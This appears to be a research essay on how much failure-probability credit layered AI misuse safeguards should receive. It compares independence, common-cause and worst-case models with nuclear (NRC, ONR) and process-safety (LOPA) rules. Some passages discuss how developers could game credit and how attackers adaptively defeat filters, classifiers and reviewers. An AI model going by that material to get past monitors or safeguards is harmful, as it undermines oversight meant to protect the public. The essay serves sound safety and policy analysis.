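The monitor cuts the claimed failure probability by 70% under independence and by about a tenth in the common-cause model. Under the worst-case assumption it changes nothing, and neither did the classifier or the reviewer, so the objection also applies to safeguards that developers already have. A company could drop its human reviewer to save money and still claim 5%. If β were really 0.1, the true joint failure probability would rise from 0.58% to 0.93%, and about 350 more of every 100,000 harmful requests would succeed.

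Adding a copy of the filter tests for the opposite error, crediting a safeguard that adds no protection, because the copy fails on exactly the same requests as the original. Assuming independence, the copy improves the claim twentyfold, far more than the monitor does, even though the monitor might actually help. The common-cause model gives the copy only a little unearned credit, but still more than it gives the monitor. Both methods base credit on the new safeguard's own failure probability, which is lower for the copy. Worst-case crediting correctly gives the copy no credit, but it treats the copy and the monitor the same until someone produces evidence to distinguish them.

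A regulator would probably notice an exact copy of a safeguard. A second classifier that runs on the same base model with different instructions is harder to dismiss as a duplicate, and a developer could present it as a separate safeguard in good faith. Such near-copies are a realistic concern because most of Yang's pairs of language-model judges were closer to worst-case dependence than to independence.

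### What developers would do to earn credit

If regulators accepted the assumption that safeguards fail independently, the easiest way to claim a low failure rate would be to add many cheap layers. In a comment on OscarD's post, Chris Leong compared this kind of defence to lining up six children in front of a tank. Ten filters that each miss half of all harmful requests would be credited with together missing only 0.1%, the same as the three much stronger safeguards in the example. If all ten missed the same half, they would actually miss 50%.

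If the regulator has not fixed the common-cause factor β, a developer gains most by arguing for a low value. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 reduces the claim from 0.58% to 0.34% without any change to the product. This is about four times the reduction the monitor provides.

Worst-case crediting gives more credit for strengthening the best safeguard and for evidence about how the safeguards' failures are related. OscarD would welcome the pressure to strengthen one safeguard, since he worries that people working on AI safety will build many minor safeguards because the main problem looks too hard. For a safety case about a superhuman AI, he would prefer one strong, easily checked argument over several weaker ones.

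Concentrating on the best safeguard can also waste effort. If the developer improves the filter so that it misses 4% of requests instead of 5%, the claim improves even if the classifier or the reviewer was already stopping all the newly caught requests. If the developer improves the classifier's miss rate from 10% to 6%, the claim stays at 5%, even if the classifier now catches many of the requests that get past the filter.

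Evidence about dependence corrects this. A developer who worked on the filter alone would have to cut its misses by two-thirds to match the 1.7% limit from the earlier test of the classifier. The developer can also test several safeguards together and treat them as a single safeguard whose failure rate is their measured joint failure probability. Improving any of them then counts if it stops requests that would otherwise have got through.

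### When evidence costs more than the safeguard

Defenders of the rule can therefore reply that developers do get credit for extra safeguards once they show what those safeguards add. This reply is weaker if that evidence is difficult or expensive to produce.

To find out what the monitor adds, the developer needs harmful requests that get past the other three safeguards. If those three fail together on 0.58% of harmful requests, the developer would have to test about 8,600 to find 50. The human reviewer would see only about 80 of the 8,600, because the filter and the classifier would stop the rest. Most of the cost is in collecting thousands of representative harmful requests and, for subjects such as weapons, paying specialists to judge the answers. If 15 of the 50 then got past the monitor, its failure rate on these requests would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to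 45%, so the developer could reasonably claim that the monitor removes at least half of the remaining failures.

For an expensive safeguard, that may add little to the total cost. For a list of forbidden terms that an employee can write in a day, it costs many times as much as the safeguard itself, and a developer who cared only about credit would leave the list out. The same problem occurs in aviation. At the NRC's *Briefing on Digital Instrumentation and Control* (2018), George Romanski of the Federal Aviation Administration said that people leave software-based safety features off small aircraft because certifying the software costs too much. He gave no figures, but he had little reason to exaggerate the harm done by his own agency's requirements.

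Much of the cost is fixed. A developer who keeps the 50 requests can try a fifth safeguard on them with 50 more runs. But the set loses value if engineers tune new safeguards to it, and an added layer may change how the others behave, so the developer has to test the whole stack again. Small companies have the most trouble with a fixed cost because they have fewer products to spread it over. A supplier could help by testing a combination of safeguards once for many customers. The reactor supplier GE Hitachi similarly used one approved report to support the same digital product at several power stations.

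An unproven safeguard also does not weaken the claim, provided that it does not interfere with the others. The developer loses only the cost of building and running it, so worst-case crediting removes a reward for adding the safeguard without penalizing the developer for doing so.

### Other reasons to add a layer, or to leave it out

A company that wants to avoid incidents has reasons to add safeguards whether or not they earn credit in its safety case. OscarD points out that returns on any one safeguard diminish, so a company may get more protection from simple measures elsewhere than from further work on its best filter. Different threats may also need different defences, and even a thoroughly checked safeguard can have a flaw that nobody has found.

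These motives are weakest for the most harmful misuses, such as a biological attack, because most victims would be neither customers nor shareholders of the company whose model helped the attacker. A company under commercial pressure may also stop adding safeguards once it has satisfied the regulator. But a regulator doesn't have to rely on credit to get safeguards built. It can require a human reviewer for certain subjects and still refuse to lower the risk estimate until someone tests the reviewer together with the other safeguards. The requirement would also stop a company from quietly dropping the reviewer.

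Not every extra layer is worth adding, because false refusals can add up, as they did in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests. Three safeguards that each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests would together block 5.9% if their mistakes were independent, and a fourth would raise this to 7.8%. If all four blocked the same harmless requests, the total would stay at 2%. A copy of an existing safeguard therefore adds few false refusals but no protection, while a different safeguard may block more harmful requests and more harmless ones.

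Suppose a service receives 100,000 harmful and 100 million harmless requests a year, and the monitor wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor would block a million more harmless requests to prevent 70 harmful requests from succeeding if the safeguards fail independently, or 59 in the common-cause model. That may be worthwhile if the harmful requests concern biological weapons, but hardly if they concern insults. A developer who decides against such a layer may therefore be right.

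More layers also make a system harder to understand. OscarD notes that this raises the chance of a mistake in the safety case, and that interactions between layers can create new openings for attackers. In *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, a white paper for the US nuclear industry, Campbell (2022) cites aviation experts who found that the complexity of diverse systems had contributed to errors that led to aircraft accidents. Campbell adds that a second system doesn't protect against a wrong requirement if engineers build both systems to meet it. Similarly, if a company's policy omits a dangerous kind of request, every safeguard that enforces the policy may let such requests through even when it works as intended.

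These drawbacks show that more safeguards are not always better, but they do not justify withholding credit from a simple safeguard that uses few resources and is rarely wrong. Worst-case crediting gives such a safeguard no more credit than a clumsy one.

### The dispute over digital upgrades in US nuclear power

The prediction that AI developers would build fewer safeguards is based on this arithmetic, not on observations of what developers do. The EU's code of practice has no rule for how much credit to give a stack of safeguards, so companies that follow it have not had to work under worst-case crediting. The closest historical case comes from American nuclear power stations, many of which still use analogue equipment to shut down and cool their reactors in an emergency.

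Since 1993, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has expected operators who install digital protection systems to consider that a shared fault might disable all the redundant channels, and to provide a different kind of backup if that would disable a safety function. The industry says this has discouraged operators from replacing old equipment with safer digital systems. Its complaint bears on whether pessimistic assumptions about shared failures can hold back safety improvements, but the operators disliked having to add a layer, whereas the objection to worst-case crediting is that an AI developer would get no credit for adding one.

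In Nuclear Energy Insider's *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization*, John Connelly, an engineering manager at the operator Exelon, said the NRC's guidance gives a shared software failure a probability of 1 unless the operator can show, through diversity or a very simple design, that it will not happen. The policy he described is close to a rebuttable worst-case default. Campbell, writing for the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's policy body, said the required diversity had created "significant system complexity and cost barriers" through extra equipment, engineering and maintenance.

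Campbell's figures concern the benefits of digital controls. One utility reported that upgrading feedwater and turbine controls had cut the rates of emergency reactor shutdowns associated with those systems by between 74% and 95%. If upgrades to protection systems offered comparable gains, delaying them would mean losing a real safety benefit. But the white paper contains no count of the upgrades that operators abandoned or put off, and no estimate of how much a diverse backup adds to the price of an upgrade.

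Thomas and Scarola (2018) make the most direct statement of deterrence in *Strategy for Implementation of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, a report for Idaho National Laboratory. They write that common-cause failure "has been the reason some nuclear plant operators have deferred upgrades", and that these operators chose costly maintenance of their old systems instead. They say this in their introduction, without naming a plant or giving a number. In a Nuclear Energy Insider survey, 39% of nuclear firms called the lack of regulatory progress in the US the biggest obstacle to digital technology, but that answer could refer to any part of the licensing process.

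Operators' behaviour is better evidence than their complaints. Exelon began upgrading feedwater controls at four power stations in the 1990s, when these counted as non-safety systems and needed only limited approval. Bill Pitesa of NEI told the NRC in 2018 that operators had installed digital controls mostly on the non-safety side. This pattern suggests that safety licensing held back upgrades to safety systems. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the common-cause policy, though, because safety systems also face many other requirements, and a more reliable turbine earns money, which a more reliable shutdown system may not.

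GE Hitachi's experience comes closer to isolating a cause, because the company supplied the same digital product to several US sites, some before and some after the NRC introduced new licensing guidance, ISG-06. Frank Novak, one of its engineers, showed the commissioners that reviews took longer afterwards. He blamed closer scrutiny of how the company developed its software, and having to wait for approval until the project was otherwise finished. Connelly also complained about the timing, saying that most operators could not accept the financial risk of spending so much before the NRC's decision.

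The best-known upgrade, at the Oconee power station in South Carolina, also gives mixed evidence. NEI said that the NRC's review took five years, and Pitesa spoke of a decade of approval and installation. A 2015 draft NRC analysis describes an unnamed operator whose dates fit Oconee. That operator applied in January 2008 and received approval in January 2010, but its project had begun in 2005, which may explain the longer figures. It answered 120 requests for information and shared 70,000 pages of documents. The burden was heavy, but diversity was only one of six concerns that the NRC raised when it accepted the application for review. The others included software quality, testing tools and communication between safety and non-safety systems.

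Cost may also explain why operators kept their old protection systems. According to the same analysis, operators had found it hard to justify upgrades on cost grounds. It estimates that parts to keep the old systems running for 20 more years would cost about $6 million at one two-reactor site and $14 million at another, excluding parts that would need a redesign. Constellation (2026) puts its digital modernisation of the two-reactor Limerick station in Pennsylvania at $167 million. That project covers more than the protection system and should bring savings, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough that some operators might have kept their old equipment under any policy on common causes.

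The NRC has acknowledged the industry's hesitation to upgrade but has not accepted that its common-cause policy was to blame. Its *Integrated Action Plan to Modernize Digital Instrumentation and Controls Regulatory Infrastructure* (2017) records industry representatives saying that regulatory uncertainty and an unclear process made them hesitant to pursue upgrades, and calls common-cause failure the lead technical issue. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), the staff paper that proposed relaxing the policy, says that operators and applicants had used the policy successfully. It does not discuss whether the policy deterred upgrades.

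In 2018 the NRC clarified how operators could use qualitative arguments, including design features and operating history, to address common-cause failure in less important safety systems. Benner and Arndt (2021), in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*, report that operators used the new guidance widely and that the industry considered it vital. Both men worked on the subject at the NRC and were describing their own agency's reform, but this response is what we would expect if the demand for evidence had been holding back small upgrades.

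Major upgrades were slower to follow. In December 2018 the NRC also offered operators an earlier decision on large projects. Hunton, England and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade*, judged that reforms had largely removed the regulatory barriers, but found that operators were still reluctant because none wanted to be the first to try the new process with a reactor protection system. Limerick went first, with support from the US Department of Energy, and in January 2026 became the first operating plant allowed to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one (NRC, 2026). The project includes a separate diverse protection system (Schumacher, 2024, *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project*). The extra layer did not prevent this upgrade, but a subsidised pilot is weak evidence of what other operators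 could afford.

The record contains much stronger evidence for the industry's claim that licensing delayed digital upgrades than for the narrower claim that the common-cause policy delayed them. Operators' most specific complaints were that they didn't know what evidence would suffice and that they got an answer only after they had spent the money. An AI regulator that adopted worst-case crediting could avoid both problems by publishing the tests an added safeguard must pass to earn credit, and by agreeing on a test plan with the developer before the developer builds the safeguard.

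## What nuclear regulators accept

Britain and the United States both limit how much nuclear operators can rely on multiplying the failure rates of similar safety equipment. British inspectors cap the reliability an operator may claim. American reviewers want to know what would happen to the plant if all the similar equipment failed at once.

### The British limit

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain. Its inspectors judge operators' safety cases against its *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (current edition 2014), which are mostly guidance rather than law.

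Principle EDR.3 covers common-cause failure in any system that relies on redundant or diverse components for high reliability. Operators have to address common causes explicitly and support their claims with evidence. Even then, they should generally claim no better than one failure per 100,000 demands. ONR judges this to be the best limit that current data and methods can reasonably support for a simple system. The limit may have to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, depending on how complex and novel the system is, the nature of the threat and the capability of the equipment. ONR would consider a claim better than 1 in 100,000 only in exceptional circumstances, if an operator had unusually good data.

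Suppose a plant has two cooling trains. Each is a complete line of equipment that can cool the reactor alone, and each fails once in 1,000 demands.

| Basis for the claim | Both trains fail |
|---|---|
| Independence | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| British limit for a simple system | 1 in 100,000 |
| Common-cause model, β = 0.05 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Worst-case dependence | 1 in 1,000 |

Multiplying the two failure rates gives 1 in a million, but ONR would accept a claim of 1 in 100,000 at best. That is still a hundred times better than worst-case crediting allows, but the operator can claim it only if the evidence supports it. If the plant's records point to a β of 5%, the operator can claim only 1 in 20,000. For these trains, ONR's limit restricts the claim only when β is below about 0.9%, and the recent American average for pairs of components is around 4%.

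A third identical train would improve the figure under independence to 1 in a billion, but the limit would stay at 1 in 100,000. If the system were so novel that the inspector applied the limit of 1 in 1,000, the second and third trains would get no credit, just as under worst-case crediting.

Because the limit is a fixed number, it does not prevent careless multiplication when the equipment is less reliable. If two trains each failed once in 100 demands, multiplying would give 1 in 10,000. That is within the limit for a simple system, even if the trains nearly always fail together and the true figure is close to 1 in 100. Only the requirement for evidence would stop an operator from claiming the lower figure. ONR does not name a figure to use when there is no evidence about overlap. When reliability data are missing in general, it expects a case-by-case analysis that covers the technical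 issues and any precedents, with an independent assessment of complex items where warranted.

### Going beyond the limit

When a safety function needs to be more reliable than the limit allows, the operator should provide at least two independent safety measures, using diversity and segregation. Segregation means separating equipment by distance or barriers so that one fire or flood cannot reach all of it.

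Suppose the target is one failure in 10 million demands. A first system at the limit of one failure in 100,000 demands and an independent second system that fails once in 100 demands would meet it. If the second system failed whenever the first did, the pair would fail once in 100,000 demands, 100 times the target rate. The argument therefore depends on showing that the two systems are independent, and ONR sets no numerical test for independence. Its examples of diversity include different working principles, manufacturers and design teams. Different working principles are probably the strongest of these for software, because programmers who worked separately often made overlapping mistakes in the Knight–Leveson experiment.

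ONR's guide for inspectors, *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), defines the limit, which it calls a "cut-off", as the highest reliability anyone can claim for a single system, however much redundancy or diversity the system contains. The cut-off is typically between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, though the guide mixes failures per year with failures per demand. For faults expected more than once in 1,000 years, ONR generally wants at least two diverse systems or trains.

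This makes the boundary of a "system" important. An operator could try to escape the cut-off by describing one system with two channels as two systems. To prevent this, inspectors have to look for shared features, and the guide gives them four kinds of dependency to check:

- Functional dependencies, such as a shared electricity supply or cooling water system.
- Spatial dependencies, where equipment in one place is exposed to the same conditions.
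- Inherent dependencies, such as a common principle of operation.
- Human dependencies, such as one mistake in design or maintenance that affects several items.

ONR also wants operators, where reasonably practicable, to avoid buying parts for diverse systems from the same sub-supplier, but acknowledges that global supply chains make this difficult for new plants. It advises them to consider using different maintenance teams. At one British generating site, inadequate inspection and maintenance left many safety systems corroded, some so badly that people disagreed about whether they would work.

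The guide's most serious example is the Fukushima accident of 2011, in which a single event disrupted all the safety systems despite their diversity, layout and segregation. ONR concludes that safety systems should not all depend on one source of electricity or any other single driving mechanism. Different designs are therefore not enough to show that systems are independent, since they can still need the same power.

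### The 2026 draft

ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), a consultation draft, would replace EDR.3 with a new principle, EDS.5. The draft explains that redundancy protects against independent failures but not against errors in design, software, manufacturing or maintenance. Because common-cause failure is possible, a system's overall reliability is limited by what its trains share, "not by the number of redundant trains". Under the draft, claims of high reliability are credible only with measures such as diversity and segregation, and operators who still cannot reach the required reliability should add independent safety measures.

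EDS.5 contains no figure, but ONR has not necessarily become more lenient. ONR (2026) explains in the consultation document that it shortened the principles by removing unnecessary narrative and separating key expectations from detailed guidance, but does not mention the common-cause limit. The 2023 guide for inspectors still has the numerical cut-off, and its next major review is not due until October 2028.

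The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR (2026) aimed to publish the final version in December, but it had not appeared by 5 December. If the final text follows the draft, the numerical cut-off will be in the inspectors' guide but not in the principle itself. That may work well enough, since ONR can revise a guide more easily than a principle as data improve. But the guide refers to the 2014 principles, so operators could reasonably ask whether its cut-off still has the same standing.

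The draft also says that when an operator analyses a safety system that has started up without being needed, the operator should assume that a common-cause failure has disabled every other safety function the system provides. For software, the draft suggests using two diverse systems when the operator can't demonstrate that one is reliable enough. Each system can then have a less demanding reliability target, provided that the design supports a demonstration that the two don't share systematic faults.

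### How the American policy developed

American regulators worried about failures with a common cause before plants had digital controls. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated nuclear power, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs systematically for such failures. Its 1971 design criteria listed simultaneous, non-random failures of redundant equipment among the matters that still needed work.

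Software made the problem harder because the redundant channels of a digital protection system often run identical copies of one program. A design defect that escapes all testing can stay hidden until an unusual plant condition triggers it, possibly in every channel. According to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC's guidance for its reviewers, only a few digital systems with relatively simple designs can be fully tested.

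The NRC's staff proposed a policy on common-cause failures of digital systems in April 1993, in the paper SECY-93-087. The commissioners approved a modified version that July, in the memorandum SRM-SECY-93-087. They classed these failures as "beyond design basis", a category for events considered too unlikely for the plant's design to address fully. Applicants still had to analyse the failures, but could use realistic assumptions about the plant instead of the pessimistic ones that ordinary safety analysis requires.

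In 2022 the staff asked to expand the policy to let applicants also use risk-informed approaches, which consider how much a failure adds to the plant's overall risk. An applicant might then show that it did not need an automatic diverse backup. The commissioners agreed in May 2023, with edits, and Andrea Veil, who directed the NRC's reactor office, issued the new text to staff that July. Veil (2023) pointed out in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* that the parts of the 1993 decision that the commissioners had not changed remained in force. One of these allows diverse displays and manual controls without hardwired connections.

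NRC staff proposed that an applicant's assessment "may" demonstrate that a common-cause failure is prevented, mitigated or not risk-significant. The commissioners changed "may" to "must", as the marked-up text in the *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows. The expanded policy gives applicants more ways to demonstrate this, but they still bear the burden of proof.

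### How an applicant satisfies the policy

The NRC published its current guidance for reviewers in May 2024. Put simply, an applicant goes through these steps:

1. It determines how important the digital system is to safety. A system that shuts down the reactor needs a more rigorous assessment than a chiller for the control room, because operators have other ways to deal with a warm room.
2. It looks for common-cause failures that could affect redundant parts of the system. It can eliminate one from further consideration through diversity within the system, testing or another method that it justifies.
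3. It analyses each remaining failure with realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach or both. In the realistic analysis, it assumes that the failure coincides with an event in which the plant needs the system.
4. It shows that the failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or is not risk-significant.
5. If it cannot show this for a risk-significant failure, it has to provide a diverse means of protection.

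The diverse means can perform the same function as the digital system or a different one that also protects the plant. The applicant has to document why the failure that affects the digital system is unlikely to affect the diverse means. A person can operate the diverse means if there is enough time. The equipment does not have to meet the full standards for safety equipment if its quality is good enough. Many plants already have a separate system that shuts down the reactor when the main one fails to, and an applicant can rely on that system if the digital failure would not disable it too.

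The policy also requires the main control room to have displays and manual controls that the same failure is unlikely to affect, so that operators can carry out the most important safety functions themselves. An applicant may propose a different approach if the plant would be about as safe.

This procedure avoids one form of excessive caution. The applicant assumes that the shared failure happens, but does not have to assume that the reactor is in the worst possible condition at the time or that an unrelated accident also occurs.

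The NRC considered 35 public comments on a draft before the guidance took effect. The NRC's *Final Revision to Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) describes the guidance as internal guidance for staff. Applicants don't have to follow it, but those who depart from it must identify the differences and explain how their alternative satisfies the regulations.

### Whether the NRC assumes certain failure

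NEI, the industry's policy body, objected that the draft pushed applicants towards giving a common-cause failure a probability of 1 or another very high value. It argued that this could distort results when combined with other cautious assumptions, such as those in models of fire risk. It wanted reviewers to accept justified best estimates in such cases.

In the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff disagreed, saying there was still too little experience to quantify the probability of digital common-cause failures with confidence, so the data did not support best estimates. But reviewers could accept conservative probabilities below 1 if the applicant justified them, and the staff would consider best estimates if later experience made them credible.

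Assuming that a system will fail is stronger than assuming worst-case dependence. If two digital channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, worst-case dependence means that they fail on the same demands, so both fail together once in 1,000. Setting the probability of their common failure to 1 means assuming that the digital system never works when the plant needs it. This is useful for testing whether the plant could survive without the system, but it does not realistically estimate how often the system fails.

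Suppose the plant also has a diverse backup that fails once in 100 demands.

| Assumption | Both channels and the backup fail |
|---|---|
| All three are independent | 1 in 100 million |
| The channels always fail together, but the backup is independent of them | 1 in 100,000 |
| Worst-case dependence among all three | 1 in 1,000 |
| The digital system has already failed, and the backup is unaffected | 1 in 100 |

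The second and fourth rows reflect the logic of the American policy. Both use the worst case for the channels inside the digital system, but treat the backup as unaffected by whatever makes those channels fail. Worst-case crediting would not make that exception, and would give the backup no credit because the backup is less reliable than either channel.

### How strong the case for diversity has to be

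The NRC's exception for diverse backups depends on a documented argument rather than a measurement. The NRC defines "diverse" here as "unlikely to be subject to the same CCF" (common-cause failure). An applicant can meet this definition by explaining why each possible shared cause would leave the backup working. That does not prove statistical independence, because conditions that are difficult for the digital system may also be difficult for the backup. If the backup failed on 10% rather than 1% of the demands that defeated the digital system, all the protection would fail once in 10,000 demands, ten times the rate in the second row.

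A 2010 report for the NRC, NUREG/CR-7007, includes a method for scoring how diverse a system is. The NRC warns reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the method and that applicants should not use it as their only justification. A score might show that one design is more diverse than another, but it cannot show how much credit the diversity deserves until someone compares scores with actual joint failures.

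Risk models of whole plants often leave out common-cause failures between different systems. NEI pointed this out when it asked the NRC to remove such failures from the draft, and the staff agreed that the relevant industry standard does not require modeling them at the level of detail NEI cited. However, the standard does require a reasonably complete treatment of other dependencies between systems. The staff added that a new digital system may combine functions that separate equipment used to perform, so one fault could affect several parts of the plant.

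For the same reason, the NRC tells reviewers to assess connected systems by the methods appropriate to the most important one. Connecting equipment can therefore expand the area in which the applicant has to assume common failure. This sensibly guards against drawing a system's boundary too narrowly, but it depends on someone finding the connection. The agency lists unidentified dependencies and unintended interactions among the reasons digital systems may fail together.

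### What AI regulators could adopt

The most useful idea for AI is to treat similar safeguards as a group before giving credit for different ones. Suppose the filter and the classifier in the running example use the same base model, and the developer has evidence that the human reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. Under the worst-case assumption for that pair, the probability that both fail is 5%. Multiplying by the reviewer's 20% gives 1% for the whole stack, compared with 0.1% under full independence and 5% under worst-case crediting.

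A developer should have to support that 1% with measurements, because AI developers can collect them and the reviewer may struggle with the same deceptive requests as the models. Until it has them, the developer can still use the American method, which needs no data on overlap. The developer assumes that the filter and the classifier have both failed and asks whether the remaining safeguards are good enough. A reviewer who misses one harmful request in five would be a poor backup for requests about weapons, and one who sees only the exchanges that the classifier flags would be no backup when the classifier fails.

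ONR's four kinds of dependency would help a developer find such problems. The counterparts in the last column are suggestions, not part of ONR's guidance.

| Dependency | Nuclear example | Possible counterpart in an AI stack |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Two pumps on one power supply | A reviewer who sees only what the classifier flags |
| Spatial | Two generators exposed to the same fire | A filter and a monitor on the same failed server |
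| Inherent | Two valves that work in the same way | Two classifiers built on the same base model |
| Human | One maintenance error repeated on several pumps | One gap in the written policy that every safeguard enforces |

The British figures can't be applied directly to AI, because even ONR's strictest limit, 1 in 1,000, equals the 0.1% that the running example gives under independence. A developer could multiply all three failure rates and still comply. A limit for AI would have to depend on how reliable the safeguards are. A regulator might, for example, accept at most a tenfold improvement on the best safeguard, so the lowest combined failure rate the developer could claim would be 0.5%. But combining two of the language-model judges in Yang's tests only halved their failures, so even that limit would be too generous for similar safeguards without further evidence.

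AI developers can also gather more evidence to justify an exception than nuclear operators can. ONR expects strong cases for going beyond its limit to be rare, because nuclear safety systems are rarely called on in practice and the claims concern very rare failures. An AI developer who wants to claim a joint failure probability of 0.1% can test all the safeguards together on a few thousand representative requests. Exceptions to the default could therefore be routine for ordinary use.

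### The missing attacker

These nuclear rules mainly address accidents. The NRC's guidance covers failures caused by hidden design defects. When an application includes cybersecurity features, reviewers check only that these do not make the safety system less reliable or interfere with its operation. ONR's 2026 draft leaves cyber risks to separate security principles. The 2014 edition lists the nature of the threat among the reasons for a stricter limit, but EDR.3 does not explain how a deliberate attack should change that limit.

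This division of labour makes more sense for a reactor than for a chatbot. Under the ONR draft, operators should avoid connecting safety systems to anything outside the plant, and should prevent changes to their logic except through secure maintenance equipment. An outsider should therefore have little chance to choose a protection system's inputs. A public AI service has to accept requests from strangers, and an attacker may be able to defeat its safeguards just by choosing the right request.

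A hidden defect in reactor software may go unnoticed for decades because the condition that triggers it rarely occurs, whereas attackers search for such conditions in AI safeguards. A limit of one failure per 100,000 demands would therefore mean little to an AI developer unless it also specified who was sending the requests and how many attempts they had.

The NRC's practice of assuming that a group of safeguards has failed still works against attackers, because it does not depend on how often such failures happen. Its assumption that a diverse backup remains unaffected is much less safe against them. Someone who has beaten an AI company's filter and classifier will also try to deceive the reviewer, whereas a software defect that disables a reactor's digital controls does not adapt to defeat the manual ones. Before counting the reviewer as an independent backup, the company would have to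 test the reviewer against people trying to get past all the safeguards.

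## What process-safety standards accept

Chemical plants and oil refineries often judge their safeguards by layer of protection analysis (LOPA). It allows analysts to multiply failure probabilities only for safeguards that have passed a test of independence. Several companies developed the method in the 1990s, and an American industry body, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), published the main textbook in 2001. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) estimates that companies have carried out several million of these analyses. Bridges and Dowell were two of the method's originators.

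### The calculation

An analyst starts with one accident, such as a fuel tank overflowing, and lists the initiating events that could lead to it. For each initiating event, the analyst calculates

accident frequency = initiating event frequency × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the single failure probability of one protection layer. Adding the results for all the initiating events gives the total accident frequency, which the company compares with a target.

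Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, works through an example in which ships deliver petrol to a depot 50 times a year. Chambers, a scientist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that staff open the wrong valves on one delivery in 200, or 0.25 times a year. The tank's level gauge can also stick. Suppose this happens 0.088 times a year, the lowest rate the industry standard lets an analyst claim for ordinary control equipment. The depot has an alarm that takes its reading from the gauge, and a separate automatic shut-off. If the alarm fails on 10% of demands and the shut-off on 1%, the results are:

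| | Wrong valves opened | Gauge sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | 0.25 a year | 0.088 a year |
| Alarm fails | 10% | No credit |
| Shut-off fails | 1% | 1% |
| Tank overflows | Once in 4,000 years | Once in 1,100 years |

The alarm gets no credit in the right-hand column because it fails whenever the gauge sticks. Gauge failures therefore cause more than three-quarters of the expected overflows, although staff open the wrong valves almost three times as often as the gauge sticks.

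### The entry test

In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, and the vapour exploded. Regulators and companies later wrote guidance on using LOPA at similar sites, in the Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). A safeguard has to meet three conditions before an analyst can count it as a protection layer:

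- It can prevent the accident without help from other layers. It must detect the danger, determine what to do and do it in time, so an alarm that nobody can act on does not count.
- It is independent of the initiating event and of every other layer.
- Someone can confirm through tests and records that it still works as intended.

In the simplest form of the analysis, two safeguards fail the independence test if they share a sensor, a valve or an operator. Analysts look for shared parts and shared causes but do not measure how often the safeguards fail together. Safeguards with no parts in common can therefore pass the test and still tend to fail on the same demands, as Eckhardt and Lee's model showed for separately written programs.

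The leadership group was especially sceptical of one person checking another's work. An operator who has opened the wrong valve may direct the checker to that valve, and the checker will confirm that it is open and miss the mistake. An operator who expects a check may also take less care. The group asks analysts to explain how the checker could notice an error that the first person missed, and to claim no benefit if they cannot. A developer could ask the same about a human reviewer who reads an exchange that a filter and a classifier have already passed.

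### Safeguards that fail the test

When safeguards depend on each other, analysts usually credit only one of them. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a 2018 note from the consultancy Primatech, offers two ways to choose which one. The analyst can conservatively credit the safeguard with the highest failure probability, or credit the one that meets the demand first.

Taking the highest failure probability is harsher than worst-case crediting. In the running example, at most 5% of harmful requests can get past both the filter and the classifier, but the analyst would assume that 10% do. Adding the human reviewer, who misses 20%, would raise the assumed figure to 20%, four times the worst case.

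This choice also means that a developer with only the filter could claim a failure probability of 5%, but would have to claim 10% after adding the classifier. No pattern of overlap could justify that increase. An assessor concerned about errors in the measured rates can allow for them more directly by using a cautious rate for the filter.

The difference often disappears because simple versions of LOPA round each probability to a power of ten, so both 5% and 10% become 10%. It matters more if one safeguard fails on 1% of demands and the other on 10%. Crediting the safeguard that meets the demand first gives 5% in the running example, the same as the worst case, but only because requests reach the filter before the classifier.

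A company that finds these results too harsh can use a more detailed method. Bridges and colleagues say that analysts cannot use LOPA when layers are not independent, and must instead use fault trees or event trees, which can represent the shared parts. *Analysis of a Complex Protection Scheme with Component Sharing between Protection Layers* does this for a chemical reactor whose layers share instruments, and reports that better modelling often also reduces the cost of protection.

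Some companies have avoided the test by describing one system as two. Suppose a shutdown system has two sensors, one processor and two valves, and needs the processor, at least one sensor and at least one valve to work. If each sensor fails on 2% of demands, each valve on 3% and the processor on 0.5%, the system fails on about 0.63%, mostly because of the processor. An analyst who treats it as two systems, each with its own sensor and valve, and multiplies their failure probabilities gets 0.29%, which is too low because it counts the single processor twice. The error would be larger if the two sensors or the two valves also tended to fail together.

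### Approaches A and B

A plant's basic control system keeps flows, levels and temperatures within their normal range. It may also perform protective functions, such as sounding an alarm or cutting the fuel supply. These functions can have their own sensors and valves but usually share a processor, called the logic solver. The Petro Solutions' *Guidelines for Counting Multiple Functions in One BPCS as IPLs* compares the CCPS textbook's two ways of dealing with the shared processor.

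Under Approach A, the analyst assumes that if one function fails, so does every other function on the same logic solver. Only one function can get credit, and none can if a failure in that control system started the accident.

Under Approach B, the analyst assumes that a function is more likely to fail because of its sensor or valve than because of the logic solver. A second function on the same logic solver can then get credit if the company has performance data showing that the solver is reliable enough. The two functions must also have separate sensors and separate valves or other final devices, and the company must restrict who can change the control program.

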